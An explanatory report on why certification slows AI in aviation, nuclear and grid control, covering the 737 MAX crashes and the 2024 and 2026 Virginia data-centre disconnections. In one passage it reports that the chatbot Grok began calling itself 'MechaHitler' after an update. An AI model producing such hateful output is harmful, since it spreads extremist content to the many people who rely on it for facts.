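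Engineers trace each requirement to particular lines of code and tests. They also trace every line back to a requirement, because nobody has judged the safety of code without a stated purpose. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and level D software only 26.

Suppose an aircraft's software should open the thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. One test with both conditions true runs every statement. Level B also requires a test in which the reversers stay shut, such as one with both conditions false. A program with "or" mistakenly written instead of "and" would pass both tests. At level A, engineers must show that each condition can change the result on its own, so they also test pulling the lever in flight, which reveals the error because the faulty program opens the reversers.

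Many other industries use a general standard, IEC 61508, and the international standards for nuclear plants adapt its approach. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once per 100 million hours. A function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail less than once per 10,000 demands. Each lower level relaxes these limits by a factor of ten.

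### Software that nobody wrote line by line

A program that runs a neural network may have only a few hundred lines of code, which multiply and add numbers, and a single test can run every line. The network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, so full coverage of the code gives almost no evidence of whether the system is safe.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies traceability as the main problem. Engineers can't connect the design a machine has learned to the functions the aircraft needs, and people can't directly understand that design. The requirements are also a problem, since engineers use learning for tasks such as recognising a runway because nobody can write down what every runway looks like in every kind of weather.

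The order of work also differs. Under DO-178C, engineers are expected to complete and document each phase before starting the next, while machine-learning engineers train a model, test it, collect more data and train it again. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of methods for certifying learned systems, which found that no single method was enough at every level. Mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and limits built into the design each meet only some of the objectives.

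One limit on automation is a simple conventional program that checks a neural network's output and can overrule it. If the network proposes a descent path for an aircraft, for example, the checker can reject any path below a safe altitude. Only the checker then needs the strictest approval. This works if engineers can define danger in a few lines of code. That is harder for a power grid, because the same action can help with one problem and worsen another. In Spain in 2025, operators reconnected lines to calm oscillations in the grid, which also raised the voltage.

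### Three billion hours

Testing can't make up for the missing traceability at the highest levels. Two papers explained why in 1993, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London. If a system fails at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, its chance of surviving $T$ hours of testing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, engineers need a test so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving it:

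$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Even a worldwide fleet of 25,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year with the same system, would take 40 years to complete a test of 3 billion hours. A single failure would lengthen the test, and any significant change to the software would restart it. Engineers can run simulations faster than real time, but the simulator would have to accurately model conditions so rare that nobody has seen them.

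Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem from the other direction. Suppose engineers begin with no view about the failure rate, treating every rate as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A system that has run for 100,000 hours without failing thus has an even chance of running another 100,000, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of running another billion. Anyone who is confident after such a test that the system will last a billion hours must have been nearly as confident before the test, for other reasons.

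The same limit applies to conventional software. DO-178C doesn't require engineers to prove a failure rate for the code, and regulators rely instead on the requirements, the reviews and the simplicity of the design. A learned system lacks much of this evidence. Direct testing is practical for functions that are allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours, so learned systems have a much better chance of approval there.

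### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, sorts AI into four levels. Level 0 AI analyses information without any link to a decision, level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI acts under a person's oversight, and level 3 AI may act with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) described this scheme to a conference of aviation authorities in September, along with the detailed specifications for AI it had proposed in November 2025.

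Those specifications were not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It was due in 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but had not appeared by September. In June, EASA (2026) also published draft guidance on level 3 and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

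An SAE and EUROCAE committee has worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. Regulators will probably accept it as one way to meet their rules, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). The draft covers only supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. The standard applies only to functions at level C or below, where a failure can be at most major. Level C is also the highest level at which 1,000 units could complete the necessary testing within weeks.

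The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and a report on reinforcement learning due in June 2027. Developers refine most large language models with reinforcement learning, so the first edition would probably not cover them.

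The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written no separate rules for AI. An assessment published in 2024 examined its regulations and more than 500 guides and, according to the NRC, found them generally sufficient, though some areas needed clarification. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that 71 guides had potential gaps, including some that assume a person will act by hand. The NRC working group placed new regulations among its least preferred options. It also admitted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

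Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* accuses the NRC of calling its rules sufficient while having none written specifically for AI. General rules can still apply to a new technology, because the applicant has to prove the system safe whatever it contains. Their main weakness is that nobody knows what proof the NRC would accept. This uncertainty probably slows the adoption of AI more than a clear rule would, but it could disappear once one application succeeds.

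Some limits on automation are accidental, because regulators wrote their rules with people in mind. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC's guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain radiation-safety tasks. The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer met a similar obstacle when it applied in December 2021 for American approval of an automatic take-off system that raises the aircraft's nose. AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed the necessary conditions only in October 2026, because it had written its existing rules for pilots who raise the nose themselves.

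### Equipment that outlasts its designers

Old equipment slows change even where certification isn't required. A large power transformer typically lasts 40 years or more. Electromechanical relays often last 30 to 50 years, and digital relays 15 to 20. Operators usually replace a plant's digital control system after 15 to 25 years, but some American reactors still use analogue controls from the 1970s.

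Duke Energy's Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, which opened in the early 1970s, was the first in the United States to replace its reactor protection systems with fully digital ones. Duke first applied to the NRC in 2005, withdrew the application and reapplied in January 2008. The NRC approved the change two years later, and Duke installed the new equipment in the plant's three reactors between 2011 and 2013. The replacement, which used conventional software, took eight years from the first application.

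A utility that replaces its digital relays every 20 years changes about 5 per cent of them a year. After three years, a fault in a new model would affect about 15 per cent of the relays, and engineers would have had time to notice it. But if the manufacturer can update relays remotely, a faulty update could reach all of them overnight.

Long service lives also do not slow the adoption of new software for operating the equipment. A transformer from 1980 carries whatever power the control room sends through it, so a utility could start using AI to plan those flows this year without replacing any transformers.

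### Is AI spreading slowly?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever errors can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of statistics to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most used simple, decades-old methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate during development but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

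Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let early versions learn on busy roads. They expect regulation to keep imposing similar limits on the pace of development.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that this argument looks at the wrong users, because the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most careful. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owner briefly withdrew it, and millions of people then went back to asking it for facts. The group also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. They could do so in a browser, without approval from a hospital committee.

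Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that having access to AI is different from depending on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. About 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

The two sides disagree less about infrastructure than they appear to. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, and most of its examples are of people consulting a chatbot. Grok's owner could update it without anyone's permission, while Embraer waited almost five years for proposed conditions. But a utility engineer can consult a chatbot as easily as a doctor can.

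They disagree more deeply about whether better AI could remove the barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor say the most important limits lie outside the technology. The three billion hours of testing are a good example, since a more intelligent system would need just as many. However, a capable AI could avoid the problem by writing conventional software with traceable requirements, much as AI has already translated old code. Engineers could certify that software under the existing rules without having to put the AI itself on the aircraft.

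Kapoor and Narayanan added an important exception in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Attackers don't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. They list power grids and hospitals among poorly defended systems, and they think freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A utility may need eight years to replace a vulnerable control system, while attackers can change tools every few months. Slow adoption therefore protects the utility from the risks of its own AI but not from AI used by attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for defenders to use AI, especially to find weaknesses before attackers do.

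### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification can also fail to catch unsafe designs. A new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within about four seconds. That rating allowed the system to depend on one sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful without properly reconsidering the danger.

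The software met its requirements. Tracing every line to a requirement and testing every branch would not have helped, because the mistake was in the hazard assessment, on which all the later work depended. The hazard could also be misjudged for an AI system that only assists a person, since its rating will usually depend on how quickly that person can notice and correct an error.

The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees, as American law allows, because it lacked the staff and expertise to do everything itself. Boeing was also rushing to compete with a new Airbus. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down the new software, MCAS. The pilots' manual didn't mention it. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information and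 that the FAA's oversight had failed.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, or one every three years on average. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came just over four months after the first. Other countries grounded the aircraft first, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

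The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and to activate only once for each event, and the FAA required simulator training. In December 2020 Congress made manufacturers disclose more about systems like MCAS, gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and banned interference with those employees' work. The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

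The certification reforms strengthened safeguards substantially, but they did not resolve all of Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The reforms had not addressed this kind of fault, which arose in manufacturing rather than design. In September 2025 the FAA resumed letting Boeing issue some final safety certificates for individual aircraft, under continued supervision.

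Airlines can ground a dangerous aircraft and put passengers on other ones, but this remedy would be hard to copy elsewhere. A grid operator that discovers the same fault in thousands of relays can't shut down the grid to fix them.

### Ways around the certificate

AI can affect a safety-critical system without controlling it. EASA says that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. That is sensible only as long as people keep checking. At the software company described earlier, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as AI increased their number. EASA also warns that people may trust AI too much.

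Automation can also affect the grid through forecasting software, which no regulator certifies as an aviation regulator certifies an autopilot. Grid operators use forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine to decide how many power stations to run. If demand reaches 70,000 megawatts and the forecast was 5 per cent too low, the operator is 3,500 megawatts short, which is more than the 2,300 megawatts Texas kept in reserve in February 2021. Operators correct most errors by updating their forecasts through the day, but they have less chance to do so if several neighbouring grids use the same model and make the same mistake.

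A utility could use AI to decide which power lines to clear of trees first. Nobody would call that a safety function, but overgrown trees helped start the 2003 blackout. An AI system that postponed the wrong work could leave the same weakness across a network, even if every relay had passed its tests.

Companies can also add AI through updates to equipment that regulators have already accepted. Under the EU's AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems will apply to systems already in service only after their design changes significantly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a law passed in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for AI used in critical infrastructure and to August 2028 for safety components of other regulated products. Aircraft and trains follow their own sectors' rules.

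How far certification limits automation depends heavily on what counts as a safety component. The 2026 law took machinery out of the directly applicable rules, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write replacements. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, warn that a narrower definition could exclude even AI that helps a forklift truck to brake. They are arguing for workers in a political dispute, but their point applies to any operator that can describe its AI as advisory. Some facilities that can disturb a grid, such as large data centres, need no comparable safety certificate.

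### Pressure for speed and the cost of delay

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to speed up reactor licensing. By July 2026 the agency had proposed a 553-page overhaul of its rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called it possibly the most consequential in a generation. In October the agency made a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactors sponsored by the energy and defence departments. In November it narrowed the role of its independent committee of safety advisers, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

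None of these changes is about AI, and the NRC says that applicants must still meet every safety requirement. But the NRC would also have to judge an AI control system, and is losing the people who could do so. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. A regulator with too few experts has to rely on the applicant's own account, a danger familiar from the 737 MAX.

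Supporters of the new rule called the old process slow and expensive, and their criticism has some merit because delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new protection system would halve the rate of dangerous failures at a plant, from one in 200 years to one in 400. Across 90 plants, it would prevent about one failure every four and a half years. An eight-year delay would therefore result in nearly two failures that the system would have prevented. The review justifies that delay only if it prevents more harm than those failures would cause.

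The cost of approval kept angle-of-attack indicators out of most small private aircraft, even though military jets had used them for decades. The indicators show a pilot how close the wing is to stalling, a common cause of fatal accidents in light aircraft. In 2014 the FAA simplified approval for indicators that only advise the pilot. The problem is larger in air traffic control, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes as stuck with mid-20th-century technology at enormous cost.

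Regulators can save time without giving up evidence when they have approved the same thing many times. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed in June 2026 to write frequently used approvals into its standards for large aircraft, so that manufacturers would no longer need to negotiate them case by case. Learned control systems have no such history yet. Operators could start to build one by running these systems alongside existing equipment, without letting them control anything, and recording every disagreement between the two.

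## Data centres that dropped off the Virginia grid in 2024

Certification slows the spread of AI into control systems, but AI also affects the grid through the electricity its data centres use. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on one power line in Virginia led data centres to switch to their own backup supplies. This removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, which handled the loss easily. Two years later a similar fault removed about 3,800 megawatts, and federal regulators still had no binding rule on how data centres must respond to such faults.

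### Six faults in 82 seconds

The main account of the 2024 event is NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025. NERC gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, but PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other states, places it in the utility Dominion's area.

At about 19:00, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kV line and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line within a fraction of a second and then reconnected it. Relays on overhead lines often do this because most short circuits, such as those from lightning or a falling branch, clear by themselves. This one persisted, and the relays at each end tried to reconnect the line three times, the first time together and then separately. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, and the relays worked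 correctly every time. Each short circuit lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

Even a brief dip in voltage can crash computers, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which take over instantly. Many of these use batteries and return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others use a spinning flywheel until a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch their load back to the grid by hand.

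Most of the lasting loss came from an extra control that counts voltage dips. Typically, if it detects three within a minute, it moves the whole site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it. Bauer (2025) called this "3 strikes you're out" in March slides titled *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

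Generation now exceeded demand, so the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes. The voltage also rose, to 7 per cent above nominal, because the lines in the area were suddenly carrying much less power. Operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, which produce reactive power.

NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level, so the event was a warning rather than a near miss. The size of the loss surprised planners, who had long prepared for a large power station to fail suddenly but not for so much demand to disappear at once.

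A rough calculation suggests why voltage is the greater concern. If the frequency started close to 60 Hz, losing 1,500 megawatts of load raised it by about 0.047 Hz. At that rate, raising the frequency of the Eastern Interconnection by half a hertz would take a loss of about 16,000 megawatts. A frequency disturbance spreads across the whole interconnection, but the rise in voltage is concentrated near the data centres. The same loss would change the frequency more on a smaller grid, such as the one in Texas.

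### A sensible setting, used everywhere

Data centre owners have good reasons to count voltage dips. Three in a minute suggest that the supply is unreliable, and switching to backup power does little harm compared with a crash. Requiring a person to reconnect the site to the grid also prevents it from switching back and forth while the trouble continues.

The setting becomes dangerous when many neighbouring sites use it. Suppose an area has 30 data centres of 50 megawatts each, and each has a 5 per cent chance of disconnecting after a fault. If the sites respond independently, about one fault in 300 will remove 300 megawatts or more. If they all have the same settings and detect the same dips, one fault in 20 will remove all 1,500 megawatts.

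The data centres had similar protection settings, even though their equipment may have come from different manufacturers. The protection worked as its owners intended, unlike the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage. Redundancy at each site kept the computers running but moved the disturbance to the grid, where other people had to deal with it. The owners had no financial reason to look for this problem, because a crash would have cost them money but the voltage rise did not.

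Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, blames the industry's habit of copying designs from one campus to the next. In his POWER Magazine article *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, he compares a data centre to a protection system that nobody has coordinated with the others. Engineers normally set relays so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the rest wait, but data centres have thousands of similar devices that all act at once.

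NERC's timings show that a little coordination might have kept sites on the grid. There were never more than four dips in a minute that evening, so a counter set to five would not have moved a site to backup power. If half the affected sites had used that setting, roughly half of the 1,260 megawatts would probably have stayed on the grid. Five would not be safe everywhere, because other lines may reconnect on a different schedule. Savalia therefore wants grid companies to publish those schedules and data centre owners to choose settings that allow for them. He also wants owners to abandon controls that keep a site off the grid for hours.

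NERC also warned that if many sites reconnect at once, demand can jump as suddenly as it fell. That did not cause trouble in 2024, but NERC advised grid companies to agree in advance on how quickly large customers may reconnect.

### Two alerts

NERC set up a task force on large customers in August 2024, a month after the event. In a January 2025 review, NERC considered whether such customers should have to register with it and follow its standards, as power companies do. In February, data centres in Dominion's area dropped about another 1,500 megawatts of load. In September, NERC issued a Level 2 alert recommending ways for grid companies to connect and study large loads.

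From the replies, NERC found that grid companies generally lacked adequate processes for dealing with the risks from computing loads. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, NERC examined about 33,300 megawatts of operating data centres, and existing models could not predict how 77 per cent of that load would behave in a disturbance. A grid company cannot include a customer's equipment in its N-1 calculations if it does not know how that equipment will respond. The switch missing from Croatia's grid model in 2021 was a similar gap, but the unpredictable data centres made up most of the load NERC examined.

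NERC's board voted on 16 April 2026 to issue a Level 3 alert, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) describes as an urgent call for specific steps. The alert, issued on 4 May, listed seven "essential actions".

| Action | What grid companies should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Collect detailed data on each site, including its backup settings, and use them in models |
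| 2 | Study how much computing load an area can support, and what would happen if much of it disconnected together |
| 3 | Review a site again if it grows, changes its settings or changes use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training |
| 4 | Test each site as it enters service, if possible with the voltage 10 per cent above and below normal |
| 5 | Make sure that ordinary faults do not cut off data centres, and help owners keep their sites connected through brief dips |
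| 6 | Install recorders that capture how a site behaves during a disturbance |
| 7 | Set up direct communication with sites and give them instructions in an emergency |

The actions are not compulsory, despite their name. NERC's alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), states that it "does not create a mandatory obligation" and that companies face no penalty for failing to implement the actions. Companies did have to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, and NERC must give FERC an anonymised summary of those reports. Some confusion is understandable, because NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that companies "must implement" the actions.

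NERC also addressed the alert to grid companies, because it had no authority over data centres that were not registered with it. Under the fifth action, companies should ensure that ordinary faults do not interrupt supply to computing loads, but this excludes load that customers disconnect themselves, as they did in 2024. The action is weaker for those cases, in which grid companies should work with owners on improvements "where possible".

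An alert without penalties can still have some effect, because grid companies can make the data and testing requirements a condition of connecting new customers, including data centres. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, applies pressure in another way. If a site's settings are in doubt, ERCOT tells planners to assume that the site will disconnect whenever the voltage stays below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and will not reconnect during the simulation. All six dips in Virginia would have met that condition. Savalia points out that an owner can avoid this unfavourable assumption by documenting what the site can withstand.

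### The second wave in July 2026

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, eleven weeks after the Level 3 alert, a mechanical failure disabled a 230-kV line in Northern Virginia. Once again, relays cleared the fault correctly and data centres disconnected from the grid. PJM called it the largest such event in its history.

The first 2,970 megawatts of data centres disconnected in response to the fault. This raised the voltage, which Dominion said caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, or nearly 4 per cent. The two disconnections add up to slightly more than that fall, perhaps because some load had already returned or the figures were preliminary.

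PJM's operators reduced output at power stations and adjusted equipment that controls voltage. They brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes, inside the 30 that the standards allow. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

The second wave makes this event more worrying than its size alone does, because high voltage disconnected equipment whose departure raised the voltage further, as it had in Spain in 2025. In Virginia the second wave was 37 per cent as large as the first. If each wave had triggered another in the same proportion, the total would have approached

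$$\frac{2{,}970}{1-0.37} \approx 4{,}700 \text{ megawatts}.$$

The disconnections stopped before that, but the ratio would be higher with more data centres in the same area or on a morning when the voltage was already high.

People contained both events by restoring normal voltage and balance afterwards, which they could do because the grid had enough slack to survive until they acted. More vigilant operators would not have kept the data centres connected. NERC's July update warns that these losses, and power oscillations linked to computing loads, develop within seconds and leave little or no time to respond as they happen.

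Computing loads elsewhere have behaved the same way. A separate NERC (2026) review, published that January, covers cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand during ordinary faults. Savalia cites NERC's count of two losses of data centre load above 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many more above 100 megawatts. He adds that such events have increased in Texas since 2023.

### What was binding by December 2026

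Regulators have usually imposed reliability duties on the companies that serve electricity demand. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) suggests that FERC's order of 16 July 2026 may be its first attempt to apply those duties to a class of customers. According to Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG* (2026), FERC told NERC to submit standards for computing loads and new registration rules by 31 December, and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC was already aiming to adopt its first standard in December, but FERC said it wanted more certainty than voluntary timetables could provide. The largest loss of load so far occurred six days after the order.

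NERC's first draft, in April, would have required registration of sites that draw at least 20 megawatts and connect at 60 kV or above. In August it split the registration role between owners and operators and raised the thresholds (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). By October the proposed standards applied to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). The higher threshold spares smaller companies from registering, but smaller sites can share settings too, and 40 unregistered sites of 40 megawatts would together match the loss of July 2024.

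Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported on 2 December that NERC and PJM had each submitted proposals to FERC in November. The first federal standards therefore reached FERC ahead of the deadline, but they leave out the most important requirement, a minimum for ride-through, which is the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM's engineers said in August that the first phase would not set this minimum and that they expected it in 2027.

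| Rules for computing loads | Do they require ride-through? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas's own rules | Yes | In force since 1 August 2026 |
| NERC's first standards | No | Submitted to FERC |
| PJM's own proposal | Yes | Submitted to FERC |
| NERC's later standards | Expected | Planned for 2027 |

The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM explicitly linked its ride-through proposal to the July 2026 event. Texas was ahead of both PJM and NERC on ride-through rules. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, says that the first facilities built to the Texas standard prove that firm rules need not slow construction. But those facilities had not come online when he wrote, so his claim is still a prediction, and he has an interest in it because his company develops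 power infrastructure.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that the rules should recognise the technical limits of its members' equipment and not single out one industry. The objection to singling out one industry has some merit, since NERC has seen similar losses from oil and gas facilities. A rule based on how a large customer responds to a fault would cover those facilities too. On the technical limits, Savalia accepts that some existing data centres cannot ride through such faults. Owners can change some settings quickly, but other improvements need new software from suppliers or equipment that takes years to install.

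The case is still good evidence that engineers and regulators learn from incidents. NERC investigated a harmless event, published the mechanism within six months and began writing rules before anyone had suffered a blackout from this cause. By contrast, the first reliability standards became binding almost four years after the 2003 blackout, and only after an act of Congress. The evidence is weaker because companies kept building data centres while regulators worked.

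### How much demand may follow

Forecasts of that construction vary widely. NERC's long-term assessment projects that American summer peak demand will grow by 224,000 megawatts in ten years, mostly because of data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*. That increase is more than twice PJM's total demand on the morning of 22 July. The projection is almost 70 per cent higher than the previous one. SAN reports that demand forecasts NERC gathered imply large loads could grow by up to 300,000 megawatts between 2028 and 2030 alone.

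The two figures are hard to reconcile unless developers leave much of what they propose unbuilt. Developers can ask for connections in several places before choosing one, and PJM's November filing lists speculative requests among the problems it wants to solve. PJM's own, more modest forecast is that peak demand will grow by 32,000 megawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30,000 of that.

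Even this lower forecast leaves little time to adopt a ride-through rule. Spread evenly over six years, it means about 5,000 megawatts of new data centres a year in PJM's area, which is more load than the grid lost in July 2026. Owners of sites built before a rule takes effect might have to replace equipment to comply. If the forecast is double the actual growth, new data centres would still add as much load as the grid lost in July 2026 in about a year and a half.
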